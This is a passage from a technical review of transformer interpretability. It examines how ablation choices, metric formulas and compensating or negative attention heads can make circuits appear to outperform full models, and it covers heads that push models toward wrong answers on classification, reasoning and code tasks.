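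Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers refine the same prediction, each correcting errors left by earlier layers. Removing a head would then leave more for later layers to correct. They also informally observed that later layers did not seem to compensate for the removal of previous-token and induction heads, which is evidence against applying this explanation to every head.

Opposition between layers is common even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written, with a typical cosine similarity of about −0.2. Strengthening the earlier layer's output increased the reversal. Removing a layer from such a model should therefore also remove some of the next layer's opposition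 to it. GPT-2 did not have this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

### When compensation exceeds the loss

A head can be important even if ablating it alone has a small effect. Gong and colleagues found that removing the Name Movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. A backup head can look irrelevant in the intact model and become important only when another head is missing, so researchers may need a second ablation to find it.

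Other heads can also compensate so strongly that removing a head improves performance. Gupta and colleagues zero-ablated the heads that contributed most to the right name in six Pythia models, adjusting the ablation to remove a similar contribution from each. They then repeated the ablation while holding the main backup heads and the copy-suppressing heads at their original outputs.

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Change in logit difference | Change with later heads held fixed |
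|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | +0.07 | −0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | +0.23 | −0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | +0.03 | −0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | −0.48 | −1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | −0.56 | −0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | −0.58 | −1.02 |

In the three smallest models, the score rose even though every ablated head had been chosen because it helped. The rise disappeared when the later heads could not respond, so their response must have caused it. The gains were at most 5% of the original logit difference, far smaller than the 2.27 that Erramilli measured after ablating GPT-2 small's two negative heads. Still, a researcher who saw only the third column might conclude that the ablated heads were harmful.

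Compensation can also hide part of a real gain. When researchers ablate a negative head, another may suppress the right name more strongly, as head 11.10 probably does when 10.7 is missing. The most direct check is to ablate the head while holding later heads at their original outputs. If the score still rises, the head was lowering it directly. However, freezing the later heads can itself do damage, because their outputs still reflect the signal that the ablation removed. In the three largest models, this damage exceeded the ablated heads' entire direct contribution.

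The table also shows that compensation is weaker in larger Pythia models, which have less copy suppression to release and whose backup heads make up less of the loss. In the 12B model, the later heads' changes added up to only 0.07, yet preventing the main backup heads from responding worsened performance by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that many heads respond in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

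There is less evidence from other models. Gong and colleagues applied their method to induction heads in eight models outside the GPT-2 family. The heads it selected mattered more than random heads in all eight models, but they mattered more than the next-strongest induction heads in only five. These 2026 studies mostly used open models released by 2024, so it is unclear how much current leading models compensate for a missing head.

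## When a circuit scores higher than the full model

A circuit scores above 100% when ablating everything outside it raises the average score. The ablated heads may have been lowering the correct answer's logit, as negative heads do, or removing them may have changed what the remaining heads do. The percentage doesn't show which happened, because it only compares the circuit's average score with the full model's.

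The size of the excess also depends on the formula. The simplest one divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which gives 87% for the IOI circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, first subtract the score of an empty circuit, in which every component is ablated:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

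Here $m$ is the logit difference, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. Suppose the full model scores 4 and the circuit scores 5. If the empty circuit scores 0, both formulas give 125%. If the replacement values come from prompts with the opposite answer, the empty circuit might score −4, and the second formula would then give 9/8, or about 113%.

In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that an empty circuit's accuracy depends on the ablation method. Pythia-2.8B had to name an athlete's sport from three options. With everything mean-ablated, it was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. With everything resampled from prompts about athletes in other sports, it was never right, because the substituted activations always favored a wrong answer.

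### Small changes to the test

Miller and colleagues also retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of connections between heads at particular token positions, but had tested it by overwriting whole heads. That test leaves all connections among the circuit's heads intact, even those that aren't part of the circuit. Ablating connections, or edges, is stricter, because each head receives real signals only along the circuit's edges.

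The stricter test gave substantially higher scores. At the circuit's own token positions, the median was well over 100%, which concerned Miller and colleagues because this version best matches what Wang and colleagues had proposed. They did not trace the cause. The negative heads may explain it, since they lower "Mary" less when they don't receive the Name Movers' output. If the edge test cuts that connection, it weakens the suppression without removing the negative heads.

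Other changes also moved the score:

- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Scores fell when the test ignored the token positions in the circuit's definition.
- The circuit did better on sentences that begin "When John and Mary", with the subject first, than on those that begin "When Mary and John".
- The score rose steadily with the number of sentences behind each average.

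Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven sentences per template. Each name makes up about a seventh of the average, so the substitute activation still carries traces of particular names. Averaging over more sentences weakens those traces, which may be why the score rises.

There is often no single correct setting, because the ablation partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what share of the letters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the letters' positions. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which deletes the positions, but not under resampling, which leaves them unchanged because every input has the same positions. Earlier work had counted the edge as part of the true circuit and penalized search methods that used resampling for omitting it. When the definition of the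 true circuit matched the ablation, all three methods tested recovered it perfectly.

### Averaging first or dividing first

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided. Miller and colleagues also tried computing a percentage for each prompt and averaging those, which gave much higher scores. An invented example with three prompts shows why:

| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
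|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 75% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.0 | 150% |

The same outputs can make the circuit appear slightly worse or far better than the full model, depending on how the scores are averaged. Dividing the circuit's average score by the model's gives 3.0/3.5, or 86%, while averaging the percentages gives 150%.

Write $r_i$ for the percentage on prompt $i$ and $M_i$ for the model's logit difference there. Dividing the averages is the same as computing

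$$\frac{\sum_i M_i\, r_i}{\sum_i M_i}$$

which weights each prompt by how strongly the model prefers the right name. The other method weights all prompts equally, so a prompt on which the model is nearly undecided can dominate the result. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.5, that prompt scores 15,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Negative scores are also misleading. If the model scores −0.5 and the circuit scores 1.5, the circuit has corrected an error, but its percentage is −300%.

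Dividing the averages is therefore safer for a summary figure, though it hides how much prompts differ. In the IOI test, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned a range of up to 50 percentage points.

### When both names occur twice

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the IOI circuit on two sets of 200 prompts where its supposed algorithm, dropping the repeated name, should fail. The DoubleIO prompts repeat the correct name too, by adding "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. Wang and colleagues had tried harder sentences that also repeat the correct name, but on the full model. The TripleIO prompts add a third mention, "Mary sat on a bench", which makes the correct name the most repeated one.

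| Prompts | Full model | IOI circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 89.5% |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 128.5% |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 258.6% |

The circuit did about as well on TripleIO as on the original task. It scored 259% because the full model's logit difference fell by almost two thirds.

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the ablation. In the full model, the heads that detect repetition can respond at the second "Mary" as well as at the second "John". The published circuit includes them only at the second "John", because no other name repeats in the original sentences. The test overwrites these heads' outputs at every other position, so it removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated but keeps the one for "John". The S-Inhibition Heads then receive only one repeated name to suppress, which is always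 the wrong answer.

On DoubleIO prompts, one of them, head 8.6, divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but attends mainly to "John" in the circuit. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking (S2 is the second mention of the subject) and describe it as a by-product of the test. When they searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found the same heads, with extra connections from the added names.

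This explanation holds even if no head outside the circuit is harmful. The ablation in effect gave the remaining heads information about which name to avoid. Mean ablation normally removes information, but removing half of an ambiguous signal can make the other half more useful.

It is still unclear why the full model can do the task at all when both names repeat. A 2026 follow-up test repeated the correct name incidentally, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to", and compared each sentence with one that named a different place, such as Cedar Park. Over 128 matched pairs, the repeated name lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference by only 0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.84 between pairs. The model gave the correct name the higher logit in 94.5% of the sentences with the repetition and 95.4% of those without it.

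At the second "Mary", the Duplicate Token Heads gave more than half of their attention to the first "Mary", compared with almost none in the control sentences. But the S-Inhibition Heads mostly kept attending to the second "John", so detecting a repeated name is not enough to suppress it in the intact model. The test measured attention without intervening on any head, so it doesn't explain what determines which name the S-Inhibition Heads attend to. A park's name is a milder distraction than a sentence about Mary, which may be why DoubleIO prompts lower the model's score far more, by about 1.4.

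### Searching for a high score

Wang and colleagues assembled their circuit by hand, but many later circuits come from automated searches. GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible subsets. Even a search that tests a small fraction of them can find a high-scoring subset that does little to explain how the model works.

A circuit can score higher than the full model when it includes heads that raise the logit difference but omits heads that cancel them out. Suppose four heads outside a circuit contribute +1.0, +0.6, −0.9 and −0.7 to the logit difference. These sum to zero, so ablating all four changes nothing, and the circuit scores 100% even though it omits four heads that affect the result. If the search then adds the two helpful heads to the circuit, its logit difference is 1.6 higher than the full model's.

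Chance can produce a similar gain. Suppose 20 heads have no true effect on the task, but each head's effect, as measured on the prompts used for the search, has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. About half of the heads will look harmful. If the effects add up, ablating those heads will appear to raise the logit difference by about 0.8, and the whole gain will disappear on new prompts.

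These risks can be examined in the transformers from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which were trained with most of their weights at zero. The paper uses mean ablation to check the circuits found in them, and acknowledges that these circuits are "by no means maximally faithful". A researcher who replicated the work ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. Choosing the correct pronoun, which the model really does, took about 10 nodes.

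In another test, the prompts had the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the right continuation was "him". Every prompt in the search paired a man's name with a woman's, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On such prompts, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the 77 successful searches returned circuits that gave it a probability near zero, which means those circuits did the task by a rule the full model did not use.

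The final rescaling also contributed. Ablation reduced the norm of the residual stream, so the rescaling amplified the circuit's output. When the experimenter fixed the rescaling at its original values, circuits had to be much larger to perform equally well.

These experiments used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits, and searched over individual neurons and other small nodes rather than whole heads. The results are more relevant to automated searches than to the hand-built IOI circuit. But they show that a circuit's good performance on the task is weak evidence that the model works the same way, even if the circuit is small and readable.

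### Matching the model or maximizing its score

A search can look for the circuit that performs best or the one that behaves most like the full model. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out that keeping the edges with the most positive effects would give a better-performing circuit but discard edges that matter because they lower performance. They therefore ranked GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges by the absolute size of their effects.

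On a task where the model names the category a word belongs to, one approximate method found a circuit that fully matched the model's performance, while circuits built from exact measurements of each edge fell short. Hanna and colleagues warn that the successful circuit may have done so well because it left out important negative heads.

Mueller and colleagues argue that both aims are legitimate but that researchers had been using the word faithfulness for each of them. Their benchmark has a separate measure for each. A method first proposes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and the benchmark computes $f$ for each size. With $k$ for the share of edges in the circuit $C_k$, the two measures are

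$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Higher is better for CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, with no upper limit. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is best at zero and increases equally whether a circuit scores above or below the full model. If a method's circuits scored 130% of the full model's performance at nearly every size, its CPR would be about 1.3 and its CMD about 0.3. If they scored 70%, its CPR would be about 0.7 and its CMD would still be about 0.3.

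On IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75, and the best methods reached 0.02 or 0.03. So automated searches can find circuits that closely match the model's average score. But if $m$ is an average over prompts, a circuit can have a CMD near zero even when it scores far above the model on half of the prompts and far below it on the other half, because the differences cancel.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) raises a different objection, that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding harmful components. Suppose a model's score of 3.5 consists of one contribution of +2.0, one of −1.5 and thirty of +0.1. A circuit with the two largest components scores 0.5, or 14% of the full model. A circuit with only the first scores 57%, which is closer to 100%, although it omits the second most influential component. The objection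 is fair for small circuits but weaker for larger ones, which include more of the small contributions that offset the harmful one.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) caps faithfulness at 1, which removes the incentive to search for inflated scores. The cap also gives a circuit at 150% the same score as one at 100%, so researchers who use it still need to report the uncapped figure.

Circuits can outperform the full model on the task where their predictions match it least. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trained small adjustments to eight models so that smaller circuits could do four tasks. Subject-verb agreement was the only task where the circuits' median accuracy exceeded the original models', at 77.7% against 76.4%. It was also the task where the circuits' output probabilities were furthest from the full models', with a median KL divergence of 0.254, compared with 0.048 to 0.089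 on the other three. Senthil Kumar suggests that the ablation removed distracting pathways, which would explain both the higher accuracy and the larger change in predictions.

### Circuits that aren't specific to their task

A circuit's score on one task also doesn't show whether the circuit is specific to that task. *GKnow* (2026), which examines how models predict gender, reports that a circuit found for one task scored higher on a second task than the circuit found for that second task did.

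Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this more broadly, on six tasks and five models. They called a circuit consistent if the same components recurred across examples, and specific if ablating it hurt its own task more than other tasks. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were very consistent. With the more common of two search methods, a median of 89% of the components found for a single example belonged to the circuit for the whole task. But on average, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

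Circuits made of individual MLP neurons had the opposite problem. Ablating a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than ablating another task's circuit, but only about 4% of the neurons found for an example belonged to the task's circuit. The circuits also depended on the search method. Circuits that two methods found for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, less than the 56% shared by circuits that one method found for two different tasks.

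Much of the overlap came from MLP blocks, which probably do work that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP blocks. These results don't directly contradict the IOI circuit, which contains only heads, but they make it harder to treat a high-scoring set of components as the mechanism for one task.

Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, report scores slightly above the full model's in a more practical setting. They looked for heads that Llama-3.2-1B uses to label Indonesian texts as positive, negative or neutral, selected about 63 of the 512, and tested them on four related languages. With all the other heads mean-ablated, accuracy on Buginese was 102.55% of the full model's. They suggest that ablation may have removed noise.

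The excess is too small to need an explanation. The percentages for Buginese fit a full model that labels 49 of 100 texts correctly, in which case the 2.55% excess is about one more correct text. Random guessing among three labels would reach about 68% of the full model's accuracy, and an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit reached 88%.

Zero ablation produced a stranger result in the larger Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows how much of the full model's accuracy on Buginese remained when only the listed heads were kept. The middle row is for heads the search had rated almost irrelevant.

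| Heads kept | Others mean-ablated | Others zero-ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 99.4% | 59.5% |
| Heads with near-zero relevance | 80.6% | 93.4% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 78.3% | 53.9% |

Under zero ablation, the nearly irrelevant heads did far better than the circuit. They also did better on average across all five languages, at 69.9% against 64.0%. Yet zeroing only those heads lowered accuracy by just 5.6% on average, while zeroing only the circuit lowered it by 16.0%. Nur'aini and colleagues conclude that a high score under zero ablation can reflect redundancy or the removal of heads that interfere with the task. They give more weight to the damage done by removing the circuit. That is reasonable here, although this measure is also imperfect because other heads can compensate for the ones removed.

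### Separating a real gain from an artifact

If a gain comes from removing harmful heads, it should also appear on prompts that weren't used to choose those heads. Senthil Kumar used 2,000 prompts to search for each circuit, another 2,000 to decide which cuts to accept, and 1,000 held-out prompts for a final test. On the held-out prompts, 91 of the 96 circuits still met the accuracy target. Scores also vary by chance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates this variation by repeatedly resampling the test prompts, and counts a difference between circuits only if it is larger than that variation.

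New names in old templates are a weak test, however. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates for the same task activate distinct circuits in a model. The held-out set should therefore include new sentence forms, especially ones where two possible rules give different answers. DoubleIO prompts separated the rules in this way for the IOI circuit, and pairs of names with the same gender did so for the pronoun task.

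The gain should also appear under several kinds of ablation. If it appears with zeros but not with means or resampled outputs, the model may be reacting to an unfamiliar input. Holding the final rescaling at its original values tests whether the gain comes only from enlarging what remains. To expose cancellation, researchers can ablate random subsets of the outside heads rather than all of them. For example, if two heads contribute +1.0 and −1.0, removing either one has a large effect that is hidden when both are removed. Searching for the most damaging subset is a stricter test, but the search needs limits because noise can let it find a subset that breaks even a good circuit.

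For comparison, the researcher needs a layer-matched random control, which ablates the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Layers matter because late heads write almost directly to the output, while early heads affect everything after them. Ablating Xu's random sets of heads in Pythia 1B raised IOI accuracy slightly on average, so a researcher can't infer anything about the heads they picked from a small gain.

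Random sets are a weak comparison for a circuit found by search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. A fairer control would also come from a search, for instance the same search run on a nonsense task. Senthil Kumar instead replaced each head that wrote directly to the output with a different head from the same layer. Accuracy fell to chance or below in 30 of 32 circuits, so the particular heads mattered, not just their number and depth.

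A control can also show that an effect that looks specific is not. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, copied one head's output from a prompt about adding times into a prompt about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21. Copying the output from another subtraction prompt instead raised it by 1.34, so the first increase isn't evidence that the head carried the instruction to add.

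Results for individual prompts show whether an average gain comes from more correct answers or only from larger margins. Suppose ablation corrects 12 of a model's errors and introduces 10 new ones. The number of correct answers rises by two, but 22 answers have changed, and the ablated heads were helping on 10 of them. The same comparison tests whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. The four IOI circuits that Zhang and colleagues examined mostly did not.

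## Heads that favour a wrong answer in reasoning and code tasks

GPT-2 small's negative heads lower the right name's logit because they suppress words that the model is about to repeat. Other heads lower the logit difference by raising the logit of a particular wrong answer. These heads often apply a rule that works on most text, such as continuing an earlier pattern, but fails on the task.

On IOI, which GPT-2 small already does well, removing negative heads mostly made the model more confident in right answers. On tasks that a model often fails, removing a head can also change the answer. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 3.0 and a wrong answer has a logit of 3.4, with 0.6 of that coming from one head. Without that head, the wrong answer's logit falls to 2.8 and the model answers correctly.

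Researchers can change which answer is right to tell whether a head supports a rival answer or suppresses copying. A head that copies labels from the prompt helps when those labels are right, while a copy-suppressing head helps when they are wrong.

Most of the evidence comes from zero ablation, so a gain could come from losing either a head's prompt-specific signal or its constant part.

### Copying wrong labels

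Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models up to 40 labeled examples of a classification task and then a new item to classify. In some prompts they swapped the labels consistently, for example by labeling every sport "animal". With 40 examples, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate after swapped labels than after correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the swapped label about twice as often after 40 examples as it did at the start.

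Measured with the logit lens, GPT-J's accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt until about layer 13, and then diverged. Halawi and colleagues therefore zero-ablated all attention heads in the later layers of three models. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Swapped labels, full model | Swapped labels, late heads zeroed | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late heads zeroed |
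|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 54.2% | 54.1% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 61.7% | 60.9% |

GPT-J improved by ten points on swapped labels, while GPT-NeoX did not improve. Zeroing GPT-J's late MLPs instead had almost no effect, so the improvement came from zeroing the heads. Halawi and colleagues also looked for individual heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item, and called them false induction heads. Zeroing five of them, about 1% of the heads, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels.

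Removing these five heads barely affected accuracy on correctly labeled prompts, even though copying gives the right answer there. When other components support the same answer as the copied label, removing the heads reduces that answer's margin but rarely changes the model's answer.

### Errors in long chains of reasoning

Models that reason step by step often fail when a problem needs more steps than usual, even if each step is easy. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* that a few kinds of mistake cause most of these failures. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B had to keep track of 50 actions described in words, 78.6% of its errors came from recalling the wrong name. The researchers could therefore study the single token where the reasoning first went wrong.

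At those tokens, the model had information about both answers. Li and colleagues examined two late heads that write the answer and ranked all tokens by how much each head favored them. The wrong token had an average rank of 2.5 and the right one 4.3. Six of the ten strongest answer-writing heads were the same whether the model was right or wrong, so earlier heads probably caused the errors.

Zero-ablating each of the model's 784 heads in turn identified four that favoured wrong answers. Zeroing any one of them raised the right token's average probability by about 0.6. On new samples, zeroing one such head corrected many errors and left most right predictions intact. The corrected predictions shared 14 of their 15 most important heads with predictions that were right from the start.

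Three of the four heads are in the model's first layer, where heads read only the token embeddings, so they can't contain a complete competing answer. They can, however, pass on information that later heads use to compute one. Zeroing a first-layer head also changes the input to every later layer. Because the errors tended to occur where the model was uncertain, even a nonspecific change might have shifted it toward its second choice.

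Two comparisons make that less likely. When Li and colleagues barred the model's first choice and sampled another token, accuracy rose only slightly on the action-tracking task and dropped substantially on multiplication and a coding task. Zeroing a randomly chosen head also worked less well than zeroing one chosen by a small model trained to select it.

When that small model selected heads whenever the larger one was uncertain, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on seven tasks rose from 41.7% to 48.5%. It reached 61.3% when the researchers supplied the exact positions of the errors. The newer Qwen3-8B, which already scored 80.5%, gained only 1.6 points without the error positions.

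These results are good evidence that particular heads can push a model toward a wrong answer it could have avoided. But the method removes different heads for different tokens, so it doesn't show that permanently ablating a fixed set of heads, as in a circuit test, would raise accuracy.

### Too many unreliable heads

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied why language models fail to close brackets in simple Python code. A line like `print(str(str(456` needs three closing brackets, which the models' tokenizers treat as a single token. The model must choose among four tokens, which represent one, two, three or four closing brackets. All seven models tested, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, were always right when the line needed one or two brackets. The four GPT-2 models were always wrong when it needed four.

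Rai and colleagues distinguished what they called sound and faulty mechanisms by applying the logit lens to each head's output to see which of the four tokens it favored most. They counted a head as sound if it favored the right token at least 70% of the time for more than one number of brackets. A head that favored three brackets on every prompt would not count as sound, because it would be right only when the answer was three.

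Of the 1,024 heads in Meta's CodeLlama-7B, 27 reached 70% accuracy for one number of brackets, six for two numbers and only one for all four. That head, layer 30's head 0, was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%. It attended mainly to the name of the first function whose bracket was still open. Most heads raised several of the four tokens at once, so the model's answer depended on small differences summed over many heads.

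Rai and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0 instead of ablating the faulty heads. Amplifying ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on three and four brackets from 0% to about 100%. Amplifying at most 60 heads brought every model close to 100%, except GPT-2 small on four brackets. Accuracy on one and two brackets stayed nearly perfect.

This shows that the models had a usable signal for the right answer and that other contributions outweighed it, but not which components those contributions came from. The errors could come from faulty heads or from a constant preference for more common tokens, and amplifying the sound heads would overcome either. Ablating the faulty heads and checking whether the errors disappear would be a more direct test.

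The test prompts also differed only by a three-digit number from the prompts used to rank the heads. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that such artificial data may exaggerate the benefit. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, amplifying 20 heads chosen using the bracket task helped Llama-2-7B solve nine more problems. CodeLlama solved one fewer and Pythia-6.9B one more. Amplifying heads chosen using arithmetic raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14.4% to 34.7%, but GPT-2 XL still got every addition problem wrong.

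In Pythia-6.9B, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy on four brackets to about 100%, so the model had duplicate ways to get the answer. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying ten reliable heads also raised accuracy to about 100%. Amplifying five more heads along with them reduced it to 4%, although a circuit search had rated those five as important. The five heads act at earlier tokens. Amplifying a head can therefore reduce accuracy even when the head is important for the task.

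### Code completion improves, then collapses

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) removed heads by zero ablation from the code models StarCoder2 3B, 7B and 15B. They tested the models on filling in missing tokens in real Java files instead of templates.

They chose the heads indirectly, using their attention patterns. An image model summarized each head's pattern, and a clustering method sorted the summaries into groups. A classifier then used the groups to predict, with 55–70% accuracy, whether StarCoder2's next token would be right. They then computed SHAP values, which divide a classifier's prediction among its inputs. Patterns from heads with high positive values predicted a right answer, and those from heads with large negative values predicted a wrong one.

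Katzy and colleagues zeroed up to 800 heads, starting with the most extreme values. For each setting, they tested 1,000 predictions that the model had originally got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. They calculated the net gain as the number of errors corrected minus the number of right answers lost. The largest net gain was 271 predictions, for the 15B model on line endings. On string literals (quoted text in code), the largest was 112, for the 3B model.

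Zeroing more heads destroyed the models' performance. The 3B model, which has 720 heads, collapsed after 100 to 200 were zeroed on string literals and 200 to 400 on line endings. Every prediction was then wrong, including those that were originally right. Zeroing random heads, or heads with SHAP values near zero, caused a more gradual decline.

Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete to produce the answer, so removing a few heads ends the competition, while removing many disables the last working circuit. They say this needs more research, and their results give it little direct support. Accuracy improved when they zeroed the heads with the most positive values as well as those with the most negative ones. If the positive heads had been supporting right answers, zeroing them should have lowered accuracy.

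The gain on line endings may also have a simpler explanation. The right answer in that task is always some form of line ending, so an ablation that made line endings more likely everywhere would correct errors without resolving any competition.

A net gain of 271 is 13.6% of the 2,000 predictions, but the sample was chosen so that half of them were errors. The ablation might, for example, have corrected 371 of the 1,000 errors and spoiled 100 of the 1,000 right answers. In ordinary use, a model that is right 80% of the time would make 200 errors in 1,000 predictions. At the same rates, the ablation would correct about 74 of those errors and spoil 80 of the 800 right answers, so accuracy would fall slightly.

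### A rival answer inside the circuit

Kim and colleagues found a circuit for syllogisms in GPT-2 Medium that shows in more detail where a wrong answer comes from. The prompt is "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and the correct continuation is "C". The score is the logit of "C" minus the logit of "B", the term that both premises share. "B" is a natural mistake because it followed "All A are" earlier in the prompt.

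Three fairly early heads, 9.9, 11.1 and 12.1, make this mistake more likely. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the first "B" and copy it, which repeats the first premise. They are like induction heads, except that they match a phrase rather than a single token.

Head 11.10 counters them. (It is unrelated to GPT-2 small's head 11.10, since the two models were trained separately.) It acts at "C" in the second premise, attends to the "B" shortly before it, and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "B". Four induction heads supply it with the information that "B" has occurred before, and later heads carry the result to the end of the prompt. Three of those later heads copy "C". Another, 19.1, also helps on this task, and Merullo and colleagues found that it lowers the logit of the repeated name on IOI.

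In syllogisms the repeated word is wrong, so suppressing it helps. The harmful heads are the ones that copy "B", and Kim and colleagues kept them in their circuit, so the circuit's success can't be due to leaving them out.

Kim and colleagues tested the circuit by mean ablation on 90 prompts. When they ablated its heads one after another, starting from the last layers, the score fell. When they ablated every head outside the circuit and restored the circuit's heads from the first layers onward, the score returned to the full model's level. The results were similar when they replaced the letters with numbers or "All ... are" with "Each ... is". GPT-2 Medium was at least 60% accurate on four of the 15 valid syllogism types, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four.

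### Do beliefs interfere?

The results changed when the syllogisms used words. Some were believable, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are mortal". Others had a false premise, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are blond". The circuit was necessary for both kinds. With all other heads mean-ablated, it largely restored the score on the believable syllogisms but not on those with a false premise.

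Kim and colleagues attribute this to belief bias, meaning that heads outside the circuit carry world knowledge that contaminates the reasoning. But if those heads had been pushing the model from "blond" toward the more believable "people", ablating them should have raised the score. It stayed below the full model's, so on balance the outside heads were helping the model reach the valid answer. They may do something that single letters don't require, such as identifying what a word means.

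The reference average could also have affected the comparison. With letters, Kim and colleagues used all six orders of each set of three, so each letter was the right answer as often as it was the middle term. The word prompts lacked this balance. The 90 prompts that contradict belief had only 35 different middle terms, while the believable prompts had 70. If the averages came from these same prompts, they could have retained a constant bias for or against common middle terms.

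The second piece of evidence comes from changing the subject of the syllogism, such as "pilots", which shouldn't affect whether "blond" or "people" follows. The change lowered the score by an average of 0.66 (spread ±1.27) with words and 0.00 (±0.64) with letters, so the particular words matter. However, ordinary word association would have the same effect, because a text about men may make "mortal" more likely whether or not the model represents the claim as true. To isolate belief, researchers would have to compare the same words arranged into true and false premises.

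Another difference between the two sets of word prompts is that the one that contradicts belief may contain many half-true statements, rather than claims that the model would have learned to reject. Kim and colleagues built both sets from general statements that a database rates as true, and used GPT-4 to pick out the arguments with false premises. "People are blond" can pass as a loose generalization, but "All people are blond" is false.

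Models also don't consistently do worse when the premises contradict belief. Llama-3.2-1B was right on 81% of the believable syllogisms and 70% of the others, which is consistent with belief bias. Pythia-410M was right on only 40% of the believable syllogisms but 51% of the others. Together, these results show that GPT-2 Medium handles words differently from letters, but they don't show that its beliefs interfere with its logical reasoning.

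### Content-sensitive heads in everyday reasoning

Heads that respond to seemingly irrelevant content are not necessarily harmful. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared people with language models on short everyday problems. In one, coffee is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the reader must say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. People chose "colder", the right answer, 79% of the time. When the problem used stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% did. Models were also sensitive to such details.

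To find the heads responsible in Google's Gemma 4 12B, they replaced each head's output with its output on a slightly different prompt. Some of these prompts changed an irrelevant detail, for example by replacing a painting with a mountain, and others changed the relation that determines the answer, for example by replacing north with south. They called a head content-sensitive if changing the detail affected the model's answer more than changing the relation did, and abstraction-sensitive if the reverse was true.

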